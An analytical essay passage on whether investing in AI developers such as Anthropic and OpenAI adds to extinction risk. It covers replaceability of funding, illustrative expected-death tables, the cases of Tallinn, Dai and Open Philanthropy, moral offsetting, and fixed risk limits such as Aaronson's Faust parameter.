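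Paul Christiano used much the same economics to defend divestment. In *Analyzing divestment* (2019), he argued that the first dollar an investor withdraws from a harmful company has a large effect for its cost. He explained why on a podcast, Wiblin and Harris's *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019). Suppose the meat producer Tyson wants to borrow a dollar. A short seller, who bets against the company, borrows that dollar from a willing lender and promises to repay whatever Tyson would have repaid. Tyson now has to find another lender, who already has more money tied up in Tyson, so he worries a little more about its failing and wants a little more interest. Other investors therefore replace most of the money, but not all.

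Divesting makes a person's investments less diversified, and for small changes the cost of this grows roughly with the square of the amount sold. Selling a tenth of a holding therefore does about a tenth as much good as selling all of it, at about a hundredth of the cost. Christiano added that if a company's shares carry little risk of their own, others will replace nearly all the money, but giving up the shares also costs almost nothing, so the ratio of benefit to cost stays the same. He still thought the total effect was "probably not that big".

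These two analyses hardly conflict. Berk and van Binsbergen ask whether divestment changes how companies operate, while Christiano asks whether its benefit exceeds its cost, which can be close to zero. Christiano's test is the right one for expected value, and a very small effect can pass it when the possible harm is extinction.

Evidence on divestment campaigns is mixed. Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023), in *Voice Through Divestment*, found that when pledges to divest from fossil fuels went viral, share prices fell for all high carbon emitters, including those nobody had divested from. Sales can't explain the fall in those companies, so the public message probably mattered. A pension fund that announces its refusal to invest might therefore have more effect than a saver who quietly sells the same amount. Davies and Van Wesep (2015), in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, expect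 any fall in price to be temporary, because investors who divest earn lower and riskier returns and so control less of the market over time. In their model, standard executive pay also gives managers a reason to do more harm when a campaign targets their company.

Neither study gives an unreplaced share for AI. One participant in the online discussion *Ethical AI investments?* attempted a rough estimate for Microsoft. The participant first argued that buying $1,000 of shares cannot make a company more than $1,000 richer, because otherwise the company would profit by buying its own shares until the effect disappeared. The participant then assumed that selling $300,000 of shares lowers the price by one cent for a month, and that a $200 fall would add two percentage points to the interest rate on Microsoft's $60 billion of debt. A one-cent fall would then cost Microsoft $60,000 over a year,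 or $5,000 over a month. If Microsoft spends a tenth of its money on AI, the $300,000 sale would reduce its AI spending by $500.

That is 0.17% of the sale, close to the 0.1% in the example of a secondary purchase. Every step of the estimate is a guess, and the participant thought the margin of error was larger than the result. The estimate also omits that Microsoft was buying back more shares than it issued, so a lower share price saved it money. The participant called $500 negligible, but at one percentage point of risk per $10 billion, it corresponds to four expected deaths. Another participant had already objected that a low probability of impact does not make the expected impact negligible.

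### A new developer, a public offering and an index fund

The unreplaced share is highest when a developer cannot find other money. Halstead, in *Is impact investing impactful*, argued that an investor has little influence in large public markets and a better chance with young companies, particularly when she knows something that other investors don't. Berk and van Binsbergen add the qualification that refusing to fund a project that looks profitable changes little, because plenty of other investors will step in, but backing one that nobody else will fund can change a lot. An investor who backs founders whom everyone else has turned down may therefore be the reason that the developer exists. If her money also persuades others to invest, the formula understates her effect.

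Large developers can run short of funding too. In autumn 2026 OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026) reported that it had secured $11 billion so far. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a month, so it could use the money immediately. Someone who puts $10 million into a half-filled round isn't taking another investor's place at that price. But OpenAI could lower the price again to attract others, and it plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027, so if she didn't invest, later buyers might provide part of the money instead.

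Anthropic's public offering, by contrast, attracted far more demand than it could fill. Hughes reported in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX* that institutions placed orders for well over $500 billion and individuals for at least $115 billion. The sale came to $93.5 billion, including extra shares that the banks had an option to sell. More than half of the institutions that bid received nothing. If one successful buyer had stayed away, the banks could have sold her shares to another bidder.

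But total demand did affect how much Anthropic raised. The banks priced the shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the company sold about 19% more shares than planned, Khaleej Times reported. Selling the original number of shares at $78 would have raised about $17 billion less. Suppose, for illustration, that the banks set the price in one-dollar steps and that each additional $30 billion of orders raised it by one step. Anthropic sold 956 million shares, so each step raised another $956 million. An investor who ordered and received $10 million of shares would have had a one-in-3,000 chance of raising the price by a dollar. In expectation, she would have added about $320,000, or 3% of her investment.

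Anthropic's existing cash also lowers the last factor in the formula. A company that can already pay for everything it can usefully do gains little from another dollar. A participant in *Ethical AI investments?* thought Google was in this position, limited by its ability to find talent and choose research directions rather than by money. It is less clear that Anthropic is, since its computing contracts with Amazon and SpaceXAI alone could cost around $230 billion.

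Money invested through an index fund goes to other shareholders. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on that exchange, on December 21, 2026. A JPMorgan analyst expects this to lead investors to buy more than $12 billion of its shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026). This buying may not raise the share price. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the same index, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

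Funds that follow the index hold about $800 billion, so a saver with $100,000 in one of them will own roughly $1,500 of Anthropic. If other investors would replace all but 0.1% of that money, she adds $1.50 to the company's funding, or about one-eightieth of an expected death at the illustrative rate. Leaving the fund could cost her more than the shares are worth to her. Christiano thought that a fund excluding unwanted companies wouldn't be worth even a rise in annual fees from 0.074% to 0.1%, although the difference on $100,000 is only $26 a year. He preferred a small separate fund that bets against those companies, which a saver could hold alongside her ordinary investments.

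The table applies the formula to $10 million in each case, again at one percentage point per $10 billion. The unreplaced shares are assumptions.

| Funding | Unreplaced share | Money added | Marginal risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New developer short of money | 80% | $8 million | 1 in 125,000 | 64,000 |
| Private round with other willing investors | 10% | $1 million | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
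| Oversubscribed public offering | 3% | $300,000 | 1 in 3.3 million | 2,400 |
| Existing shares, held directly or through a fund | 0.1% | $10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

### Whether one investor can make a difference

Many investors would reply that their own purchase makes no difference. Philosophers have long argued over the same claim about voting, pollution and eating meat. *What Is the Point of Helping?* adapts an example from Derek Parfit in which many people each have a pint of water, and equally many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert. If the people pool their water and share it among the men, they relieve great suffering. But one pint divided among so many gives each man too little to notice. Each person can therefore say that keeping her own pint would leave nobody worse off, but if they all keep their pints, the men get nothing.

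Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answered that if many acts together cause a harm, at least one of them must make a difference, possibly a large one. Imagine a shop that orders another hundred chickens whenever it has sold a hundred. Only one buyer in every hundred triggers an order. A buyer who doesn't know her position therefore has a 1% chance of causing the farm to raise a hundred more chickens, or one chicken in expectation. Likewise, if Anthropic's share price moved in one-dollar steps, almost every buyer would have no effect on the price, but the few who did would each bring the company nearly a billion dollars.

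Budolfson (2018) criticized this use of expected consequences in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains Budolfson's point that someone who learns about buffers in a supply chain may become confident that she is far from any threshold, which makes her expected effect much smaller than the average. The queue for Anthropic's shares was a buffer of this kind. Orders were more than six times the size of the sale, so a buyer could be nearly certain that the offering would succeed without her, though less certain that she had no effect on the price.

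Another post on the same blog, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), replies that the strongest arguments of this type apply to groups as well. If a buffer is so large that one person's refusal achieves nothing, the refusals of everyone who shares her moral view may achieve nothing either. In that case the group makes no difference, so there is no puzzle about individuals doing harm together while each is blameless. If the group is large enough to exhaust the buffer, one member's refusal must be the one that exhausts it, and each member has some chance of being that person. Whether enough investors are worried to exhaust the buffer is an empirical question, and for listed shares Berk and van Binsbergen's 80% figure suggests that there are too few.

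The philosopher Julia Nefsky raises the deeper objection that there may be no threshold, and *What Is the Point of Helping?* accepts it. If each extra drop of water is too small to feel, it is hard to point to the drop that relieves a man's thirst. This is a serious problem for Kagan when the harm is a matter of degree, but extinction is not. Nefsky's survey of the debate, as *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* describes it, separates an extremely small chance of making a difference, as in voting, from a chance of making only a tiny difference. Funding AI resembles voting because, although a developer may turn the money into only slightly more computing power or a slightly earlier launch, humanity either survives or does not.

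Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that an explanation of why a person should act must start with how her act could be a means to the outcome. Other considerations, such as taking part in something bad, can only build on that. For catastrophic risk, the starting point is the marginal risk each funder adds, so "I make no difference" cannot be a complete defense. If 100,000 investors each dismissed a one-in-a-million risk, together they would add ten percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. They would have to invest $1 trillion in total, which is now conceivable for this industry.

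### Money that might lower the risk

An extra dollar of funding may lower the risk. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared that it was not on a path to develop AI safely. If they were right, money for Anthropic could lower the risk by making it more likely that a careful developer builds superintelligence first. But Anthropic launched Claude a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the two companies have been "neck-and-neck competitors" ever since, as WGCU put it. A second strong developer gives the first a reason to hurry, so the same investment can also leave everyone less time to develop AI safely.

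Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 15% if a careful developer builds superintelligence first and 25% if a careless one does. An extra $10 billion that raises the careful developer's chance of being first by five percentage points lowers the total risk by half a point. But if the money also brings superintelligence three months closer, and a year of safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 18%, the lost research time adds that half point back. The money would still reduce the risk overall if it brought superintelligence only two months closer, but would increase it at four months. An investor would need to know both effects quite precisely to tell whether her money raises or lowers the risk, and nobody has measured either.

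Uncertainty about whether the money raises or lowers the risk makes its expected effect smaller, but the effect is zero only if the two possibilities balance exactly. Suppose the investor who adds $1 million thinks it 60% likely that her money lowers the risk by one percentage point per $10 billion, and 40% likely that it raises the risk at the same rate. In expectation, she saves 1,600 lives. If the odds were reversed, she would cause 1,600 expected deaths. Since she also stands to profit from investing, she has good reason to distrust her judgment if it comes out slightly in favor.

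Funding one developer may also reduce what another can raise. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic's listing put pressure on OpenAI, and that some investors saw OpenAI as the company it hurt most. If each dollar for Anthropic means a dollar less for OpenAI, their combined funding stays the same, and the effect on risk depends only on the difference in how careful the two companies are. The evidence that Anthropic's funding reduces OpenAI's is weak, because investors were turning against AI companies generally at the time, which could explain OpenAI's trouble by itself.

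Christiano's podcast interview suggests a way to favor a more careful AI developer without adding to the total funding of AI developers. He described two poultry companies that make similar products, one of which treats its animals much worse. An investor can buy shares in the better company and bet against the worse one. This largely cancels out the risks the companies share, and it slightly lowers the better company's cost of capital while slightly raising the other's. An investor who trusted one AI developer more than its rival could do the same if both were listed. Anthropic's shares are listed, but until OpenAI's are too, she has no simple way to bet against OpenAI.

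## Funding a developer to influence it or to pay for safety work

Some of the earliest funders of AI developers believed that AI might end humanity, and invested partly for that reason. They hoped to displace investors who didn't care about safety, gain influence inside the company, or spend the profits on making AI safer. Extra money for a developer may raise the risk of catastrophe, so each plan works only if the funder lowers that risk by more than the money raises it.

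### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, has acted on all three hopes. He became worried about AI after spending four hours with Yudkowsky in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. In 2020 he put the chance that humanity would not survive the century at one in six, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. He invested early in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and sat on its board. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports that he told an Estonian newspaper he invested in AI companies simply to be there and talk to people.

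In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He welcomed a company focused on safety, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor might speed up the others. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted, instead of taking one himself. He invested again in 2022, bringing his total to about $60 million.

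By spring 2023 he thought the strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published an open letter asking AI developers to pause new research for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. He said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but that "Plan A failed". He still considered Anthropic much more careful than its rivals, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing such work.

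Displacing careless investors can still increase the AI industry's total funding. Displacement works only if those investors would otherwise have supplied the money, in which case the unreplaced share is low and the developer gains little. But they still have their money and may put it into another AI developer. If they do, a worried investor's $10 million adds $10 million to the industry's funding, even though it adds nothing to the company she chose. In return, that company has more careful shareholders, which helps only if shareholders influence what it does. Tallinn thought Anthropic's founders wanted investors like him to keep venture capitalists' pursuit of profit from shaping their early strategy. That may have mattered for a year or two, but by June 2026 his round made up less than a thousandth of all the money Anthropic had raised.

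Tallinn has since defended investing in AI mainly on the grounds that he spends the gains on AI safety, which is roughly how he describes his policy. He argues that refusing to invest would achieve little because well-known founders can easily raise money elsewhere, while his giving grows with his wealth and matters most in futures where AI advances quickly. He doesn't find it obvious that the world would be better if he had turned Anthropic down. CzechCrunch reports that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offering price, about 260 times what he had paid.

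### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI safety, was also invited to invest in Anthropic's first round but declined. Each $100,000 invested on Tallinn's average terms would have been worth about $26 million at the public offering.

Dai did not want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He also did not want to take part personally in something that he thought raised the risk, or to bias his own thinking and statements in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had invited several people known for worrying about AI to invest, and it seemed to Dai that it wanted their implicit endorsement. He doubted that it wanted them to hold it to account because, as he remembers the terms, people like him would have invested through a separate legal entity whose manager held all the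 votes.

Someone objected that Dai could have invested in Anthropic and said publicly that he disapproved of it. His money was trivial compared with the company's other funding, so withholding it did not hurt the company. Another participant replied that an investor who criticizes a startup can expect to be left out of its later funding rounds, and that much of Anthropic's early staff joined because people concerned with safety seemed to support it. Tallinn agrees that signaling approval was a serious concern and says it made him hesitate. He thinks having investors who worried about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit, but he is unsure.

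The marginal-risk formula counts only money, but an investor's name can also help a developer. Suppose an investor puts in $100,000 that others would have supplied anyway. If a researcher whose work is worth $1 million to the company joins because of her name, she has given the company ten times what she invested, and her effective unreplaced share is 1,000% instead of zero. A famous critic of AI who invests a small sum could therefore do more harm than an unknown investor who invests a large one. Dai's refusal makes most sense if his name was worth more to Anthropic than his money.

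### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on anything the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organizations that worked only on reducing risk.

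By Hoffman's count in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else for the board seat, namely Open Philanthropy's public support. The same reasoning applies to any funder who hopes for influence. A developer has little reason to offer influence in exchange for money it could easily get elsewhere, so a funder who has been offered it should suspect that either her money or her public support is harder to replace than she thought.

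People disagree about how much the grant sped up OpenAI. One critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of a model impressive enough to attract large investors. If OpenAI could otherwise afford 100 draws, the 30 more funded by the grant would raise its chance of at least one success from 63% to 73%. If it could otherwise afford 300, they would raise it only from 95% to 96%. A defender of the grant, after rereading messages from the time, thought that without it OpenAI would most likely have raised private money and set up its for-profit company sooner, so the grant may have slowed OpenAI down. The defender also rejected the urn comparison, because laboratories can raise money on an exciting story and smaller results along the way.

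It is even harder to say what the seat achieved. The same defender said that Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that one board member's influence is difficult to establish. According to a secondhand account, an Open Philanthropy researcher believed the seat had led to good changes but could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement. If each $10 billion adds one percentage point of risk and the unreplaced share is 10%, the $30 million would have raised the risk by three in a million. A board member would need little influence to offset that. But the seat also had to be worth more than $30 million of ordinary safety work, and the public evidence does not show that it was.

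Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may have helped the partnership work, but they also made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge impartially whether OpenAI had become "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks", one of its tests for renewing the grant.

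### When the returns justify the investment

A funder who plans to give her profits to safety work can compare the two effects directly. Investing lowers the total risk if

excess return × chance it is paid in time × risk reduced per safety dollar > unreplaced share × risk added per developer dollar

The excess return is the profit on each dollar beyond what an investment unrelated to AI would have earned. Only the excess counts because she could have given away the profit from the unrelated investment too. The formula assumes she gives all of the excess to safety work.

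Suppose she invests $10 million, expects an excess return of five dollars per dollar, sees a 50% chance that the money will arrive in time to be useful, and has an unreplaced share of 0.1. The developer gains $1 million, and safety work gains $25 million in expectation. Investing lowers the risk if a safety dollar is more than 4% as effective at lowering the risk as a developer dollar is at raising it. The table gives this threshold for other illustrative assumptions.

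| Case | Excess return given to safety work | Chance it is paid in time | Unreplaced share | Minimum effectiveness of a safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5 | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| New developer short of money | 5 | 50% | 80% | 32% |
| Returns probably too late | 5 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Only 15% of the gain goes to safety work | 0.75 | 50% | 10% | 27% |
| Existing shares in a listed company | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
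| Funder's name is worth ten times her money | 5 | 50% | 1,000% | 400% |

At the illustrative developer rate of one percentage point per $10 billion, the 4% means that safety work must lower the risk by one point for every $250 billion spent. One adviser to safety donors guessed in 2026 that another $1 billion for safety nonprofits would be worth as much as lowering the risk of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points, which is nearly 40 times the required reduction per dollar. But the adviser called many of these estimates unstable, and thought that such nonprofits could use only about $7 billion, in today's money, before superintelligence arrives. If the true developer rate were 40 times higher than the illustrative one, the investment would not meet this requirement.

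Tallinn's return makes it easy to overstate the excess return an investor can expect. NDTV Profit reports that people familiar with his 2021 investment told CNBC he did not expect it to be profitable. If so, the prospect of giving away the gains can't have justified the investment when he made it, however much good the money does now. An investor who buys Anthropic shares today would need them to rise at least sixfold for an excess return of five. Based on the offering price, that would value the company at about $9 trillion. She should expect far less unless she has information that the share price doesn't reflect. If she does, she can make the same profit by buying existing shares instead of new ones, while adding much less to the company's funding.

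Timing is a more serious difficulty, because money that arrives after a catastrophe is useless. Tallinn still cannot sell his shares, more than five years after the first round. He has called this a big constraint on his giving, and concedes that his policy does not work well if superintelligence comes very soon. People who are especially worried because they expect superintelligence within a few years therefore have the least reason to invest in order to donate later.

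The returns also arrive only if the developer succeeds. Tallinn counts this in favor of investing, because in those futures AI advances quickly and safety work is most urgent. But many other safety donors also hold Anthropic shares, so if the company does well, they will all be rich at the same time, and the best safety projects may already have enough money. The 4% threshold applies to safety dollars spent in that future. If each does only a quarter as much good as a dollar given today, the threshold for today's dollars is 16%.

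A biased funder may get any of these numbers wrong. Anthropic seems to worry about this bias among its staff. Fortune (2026) reports that it has asked job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. An outside investor has the same conflict of interest, and may also keep quiet about a law that would be good for the world but bad for Anthropic's share price. Tallinn publicly questioned whether Anthropic should be doing its work at all while he held a large stake, which is some evidence that people can resist this bias. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This removes the personal motive, though the nonprofit will still have more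 to give away if Anthropic does well.

### How much of the wealth has reached safety work

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* values at about $80 billion. The same article, citing TechCrunch, estimates that employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and that the company will match them with about $53 billion.

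Very little of this has reached safety work so far. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. In a sale that Anthropic arranged for its staff in early 2026, about $250 million went to donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors can recommend grants. That is just over 0.2% of the founders' pledge, and donors may leave the money there for years or give it to other causes. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers, which may be worthwhile but does little to prevent a catastrophe.

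More should follow in 2027. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and also supports global health and animal welfare. The adviser to safety donors guessed that useful safety work would get about 17% of the founders' wealth and 14% of the staff's, so the table includes a 15% case.

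Some of that money may also be less useful than it looks, because organizations that evaluate Anthropic's models or argue for restrictions on the company could come to depend on donors whose wealth is in its shares. Drug companies create a similar problem when they pay for research on their own products, even if the researchers are honest. Donors could avoid some of this by funding critics who want to slow Anthropic down, but people who made their fortunes there are probably less inclined to.

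### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Tallinn's argument that others would have replaced his money treats each investor's choice separately. He accepts that critics have a fair point about the policy he shares with other worried investors. He connects this with functional decision theory, which holds that a person should choose as if deciding what her way of reasoning will produce wherever anyone uses it. If 20 investors reason in exactly the same way about the same offer, they will all accept or all refuse, so each should compare those two outcomes.

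Reasoning by policy can change the answer. Suppose that each of the 20 has $10 million to invest. Others would replace 90% of the money if one investor refused, but only half of the $200 million if all 20 did. The unreplaced share rises from 10% to 50%, so to justify investing, a safety dollar must be at least 20% as effective as a developer dollar, up from 4%. The group's donations would also be 20 times larger than one investor's, so the last of them might go to weaker projects. But reasoning by policy does not always favor refusal. If safety dollars were 30% as effective as developer dollars, all 20 should still invest.

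Dai proposed a theory closely related to functional decision theory, but he relies on neither here. He says he is very confused about how to apply them in practice and mostly uses standard game theory and common-sense ethics. He suspects that hardly anyone's decision is tied to his in the way these theories require, perhaps only those of copies of himself in other possible universes. People differ in their tolerance for risk, their feelings about money and their moral views, all of which affect whether they invest. Another participant added that someone who refuses because of functional decision theory is at most deciding for others who also accept it.

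The Anthropic round supports Dai's doubts. Dai and Tallinn had similar fears and received similar invitations, yet Tallinn invested and Dai refused. Tallinn points out that his policy resembles that of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, but this doesn't show that any of them would have acted differently if he had. Worried investors also don't need this theory to act together, since Anthropic approached a small community whose members knew one another and could have agreed to refuse. Tallinn thinks venture capitalists would then have supplied the money, possibly at a better price for the founders. If he is right, the unreplaced share was low even for the whole group.

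### Whether safety work can offset the harm

Under the break-even condition, a risk that the funder removes can cancel one that she adds. Philosophers call it moral offsetting when someone does something beneficial to make an otherwise wrong act permissible. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson imagine Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety measures that save at least as many people elsewhere. Marvin has plainly acted wrongly, even if the total number of deaths is no higher.

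They separate offsets that prevent the original harm from those that compensate its victims and those that benefit other people. Marvin's gift does nothing for the family. Similarly, if an investor helped to cause a catastrophe, her gift to a malaria charity would do nothing for the victims, and even before the catastrophe, most of the people she exposed to the risk would get nothing from it. She might save more people than she could expect her investment to kill, but on views that forbid Marvin's bargain, her donations can make the investment permissible only if they lower that risk for the people she exposed to it.

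John and colleagues reject the common view that carbon offsets pass this test because a traveler who flies and pays for trees leaves no extra carbon in the air. Weather is chaotic, so emitting carbon in one place and removing it in another changes where and when storms strike, and therefore whom they kill. The traveler harms some people and protects others, much as Marvin does. Barry and Cullity (2021) hold that pairing an act that raises a risk with one that lowers it by the same amount sometimes makes both permissible. In a later exchange, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, they distinguish possibly changing who suffers a harm from making someone's prospects worse. If nobody could have known whom the storms would strike, the traveler may have made no one's prospects worse.

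The argument about weather is much weaker when the harm is human extinction. An investor who adds to that risk endangers everyone alive, and everyone gains from safety work that lowers it. If the two changes are equal and simultaneous, each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe stays the same. This is the best case for offsetting, and much stronger than the traveler's. But the expected harm is also far larger. John and colleagues estimate that one return flight from London to Thailand causes 0.0009 expected deaths. At the illustrative rate, a $10 million investment with an unreplaced share of 10% causes as many expected deaths as nearly nine million such flights.

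In practice the changes don't happen at the same time. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) argues that, for climate change, the delay between emitting and offsetting can itself increase the risk. An investor who put money into Anthropic in 2021 and can't give away the proceeds until 2027 leaves people exposed to the added risk for six years. Some of them will die of other causes before the safety work begins, so they bear the risk without ever receiving the protection.

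It may also matter which danger the donations reduce. Barry and Cullity think that removing carbon from the air often makes emitting permissible, but that preventing someone else's emissions typically does not. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that this distinction is as important as they think. If Barry and Cullity are right, an investor in one developer should pay for work that makes that developer's systems safer, and can't make up for her investment by reducing the danger from a rival. This requirement is strange for people who would die in either catastrophe, since their chance of survival is the same whichever danger she reduces.

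John and colleagues object more generally that a theory allowing this kind of offsetting must either let people offset any wrong, however terrible, or draw an implausibly sharp line between wrongs they can offset and wrongs they can't. A funder can avoid this problem by paying for safety work with money she already has instead of investing in a developer. Tallinn would reply that his investments made him rich enough to give billions. Only funders whose returns are large and arrive in time can give that answer, and none of them can be sure of either when they invest.

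## Fixed limits on acceptable risk

A funder who distrusts estimates of unreplaced shares, future returns and the value of safety work can use a simpler rule, a risk threshold, which is a fixed probability of catastrophe above which she refuses to finance an activity, whatever its benefits. A break-even probability, by contrast, rises with the benefits, from 33% to 97% in Bostrom's simplest model as the extra years of life increase. A funder with a 2% threshold refuses a 3% risk however many years success would add, and she may also refuse a risk below 2% if the benefits are too small.

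### The Faust parameter

In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Strictly, this is a break-even probability for one particular benefit. Someone might accept 2% for the answers alone and 5% for the answers and a cure for aging. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats it as a limit on AI development as a whole, so that Aaronson would not consider an extinction risk below 2% sufficient reason to halt it. A funder needs a limit that covers all the benefits of AI development, because no developer offers only the answers.

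Some readers mistook the 2% for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that he had only stated a limit, but he then gave a forecast as well. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, which was also his limit. He thought it about as likely, or more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favored continuing "with extreme caution".

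Häggström does not publish his own limit on acceptable risk, but he places it far below the current risk from AI, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He also places it far above 10⁻³⁰, because nobody could follow a limit of zero and even crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global disaster.

He is reluctant to derive a limit from expected deaths alone. He thinks the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction deserve very serious weight. But decision theorists have long disagreed about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, so he will not call the risk forbidden based on that calculation. A funder with a fixed limit can avoid this dispute, but she then needs another way to choose the limit.

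### How small risks accumulate

Häggström warns against applying the Faust parameter to one model at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The probability of surviving n such releases is 0.98^n, which first drops below half after 35 releases, at 49.3%, and is 13% after 100.

The calculation holds even if the releases are not independent, as long as each carries a 2% risk given everything that has happened before. Developers may learn from each release that goes well, but if they use that knowledge to release something more powerful, until the risk is back at 2%, the total still grows. It stays small only if the risk per release falls. If the first release carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 2%.

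*On extinction risk over time and AI* makes the stronger claim that anyone who accepts a risk of extinction once can be persuaded to accept it again, and compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. Since repeated risks make extinction nearly certain, it concludes that people must refuse all further risks of this kind. That doesn't follow, because a society could accept 2% in total and then stop. The argument is better as a warning about behavior, since people who plan to stop later may keep finding reasons to put it off. One commenter replied that successful superintelligence would differ from the other risks because it promises lasting safety, with no such risks after it. If so, the limit should cover the whole period until that safety is reached.

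A separate limit for each developer has the same fault as one for each release. Ten developers that each used up a 2% allowance would together create an 18% risk, and employees could get a fresh allowance by leaving to start an eleventh. Extinction is equally bad for people whichever developer's model causes it, so the limit should apply to the whole industry and to the total risk over time. A 2% limit spread over 35 releases allows each a risk of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. With ten times as many releases, each would be allowed only one in 17,000.

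### Limits in other fields

Safety regulators have used numerical limits on risk for decades. In its 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for most workers, and above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public whom an industry endangers. The agency has a stricter rule for large accidents at a single site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks for how often a reactor might suffer serious core damage and how often it might release a large amount of radioactive material early in an accident.

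| Limit | Probability | Counted per | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| British guidance, workers | 1 in 1,000 | Person per year | Death of that person |
| British guidance, public | 1 in 10,000 | Person per year | Death of that person |
| British guidance, major accidents | 1 in 5,000 | Site per year | At least 50 deaths at once |
| US nuclear benchmark | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor per year | Serious core damage |
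| US nuclear benchmark | 1 in 100,000 | Reactor per year | Large early release of radioactive material |
| Aaronson | 1 in 50 | AI development as a whole | Existential catastrophe |

Applying these limits to extinction requires choosing whether to hold constant each person's risk or the expected number of deaths. If the whole population faced a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, each person would bear the risk that the British guidance allows for the public. That adds up to about 1% over a century, and of the published estimates of AI risk, only the superforecasters' 0.38% and LeCun's figure of under 0.01% are lower. But the rule for major accidents permits only 0.01 expected deaths per site per year. Holding that constant for an accident that kills 8 billion people gives a limit of one in 800 billion a year, which is 80 million times stricter than the limit based on individual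 risk.

The risk allowed by the nuclear benchmarks also adds up across reactors. If 400 reactors all ran at the limit for core damage, the world should expect one damaged core every 25 years. That may be tolerable, because such an accident often kills few people or none and, unlike an extinction, leaves engineers who can learn from it.

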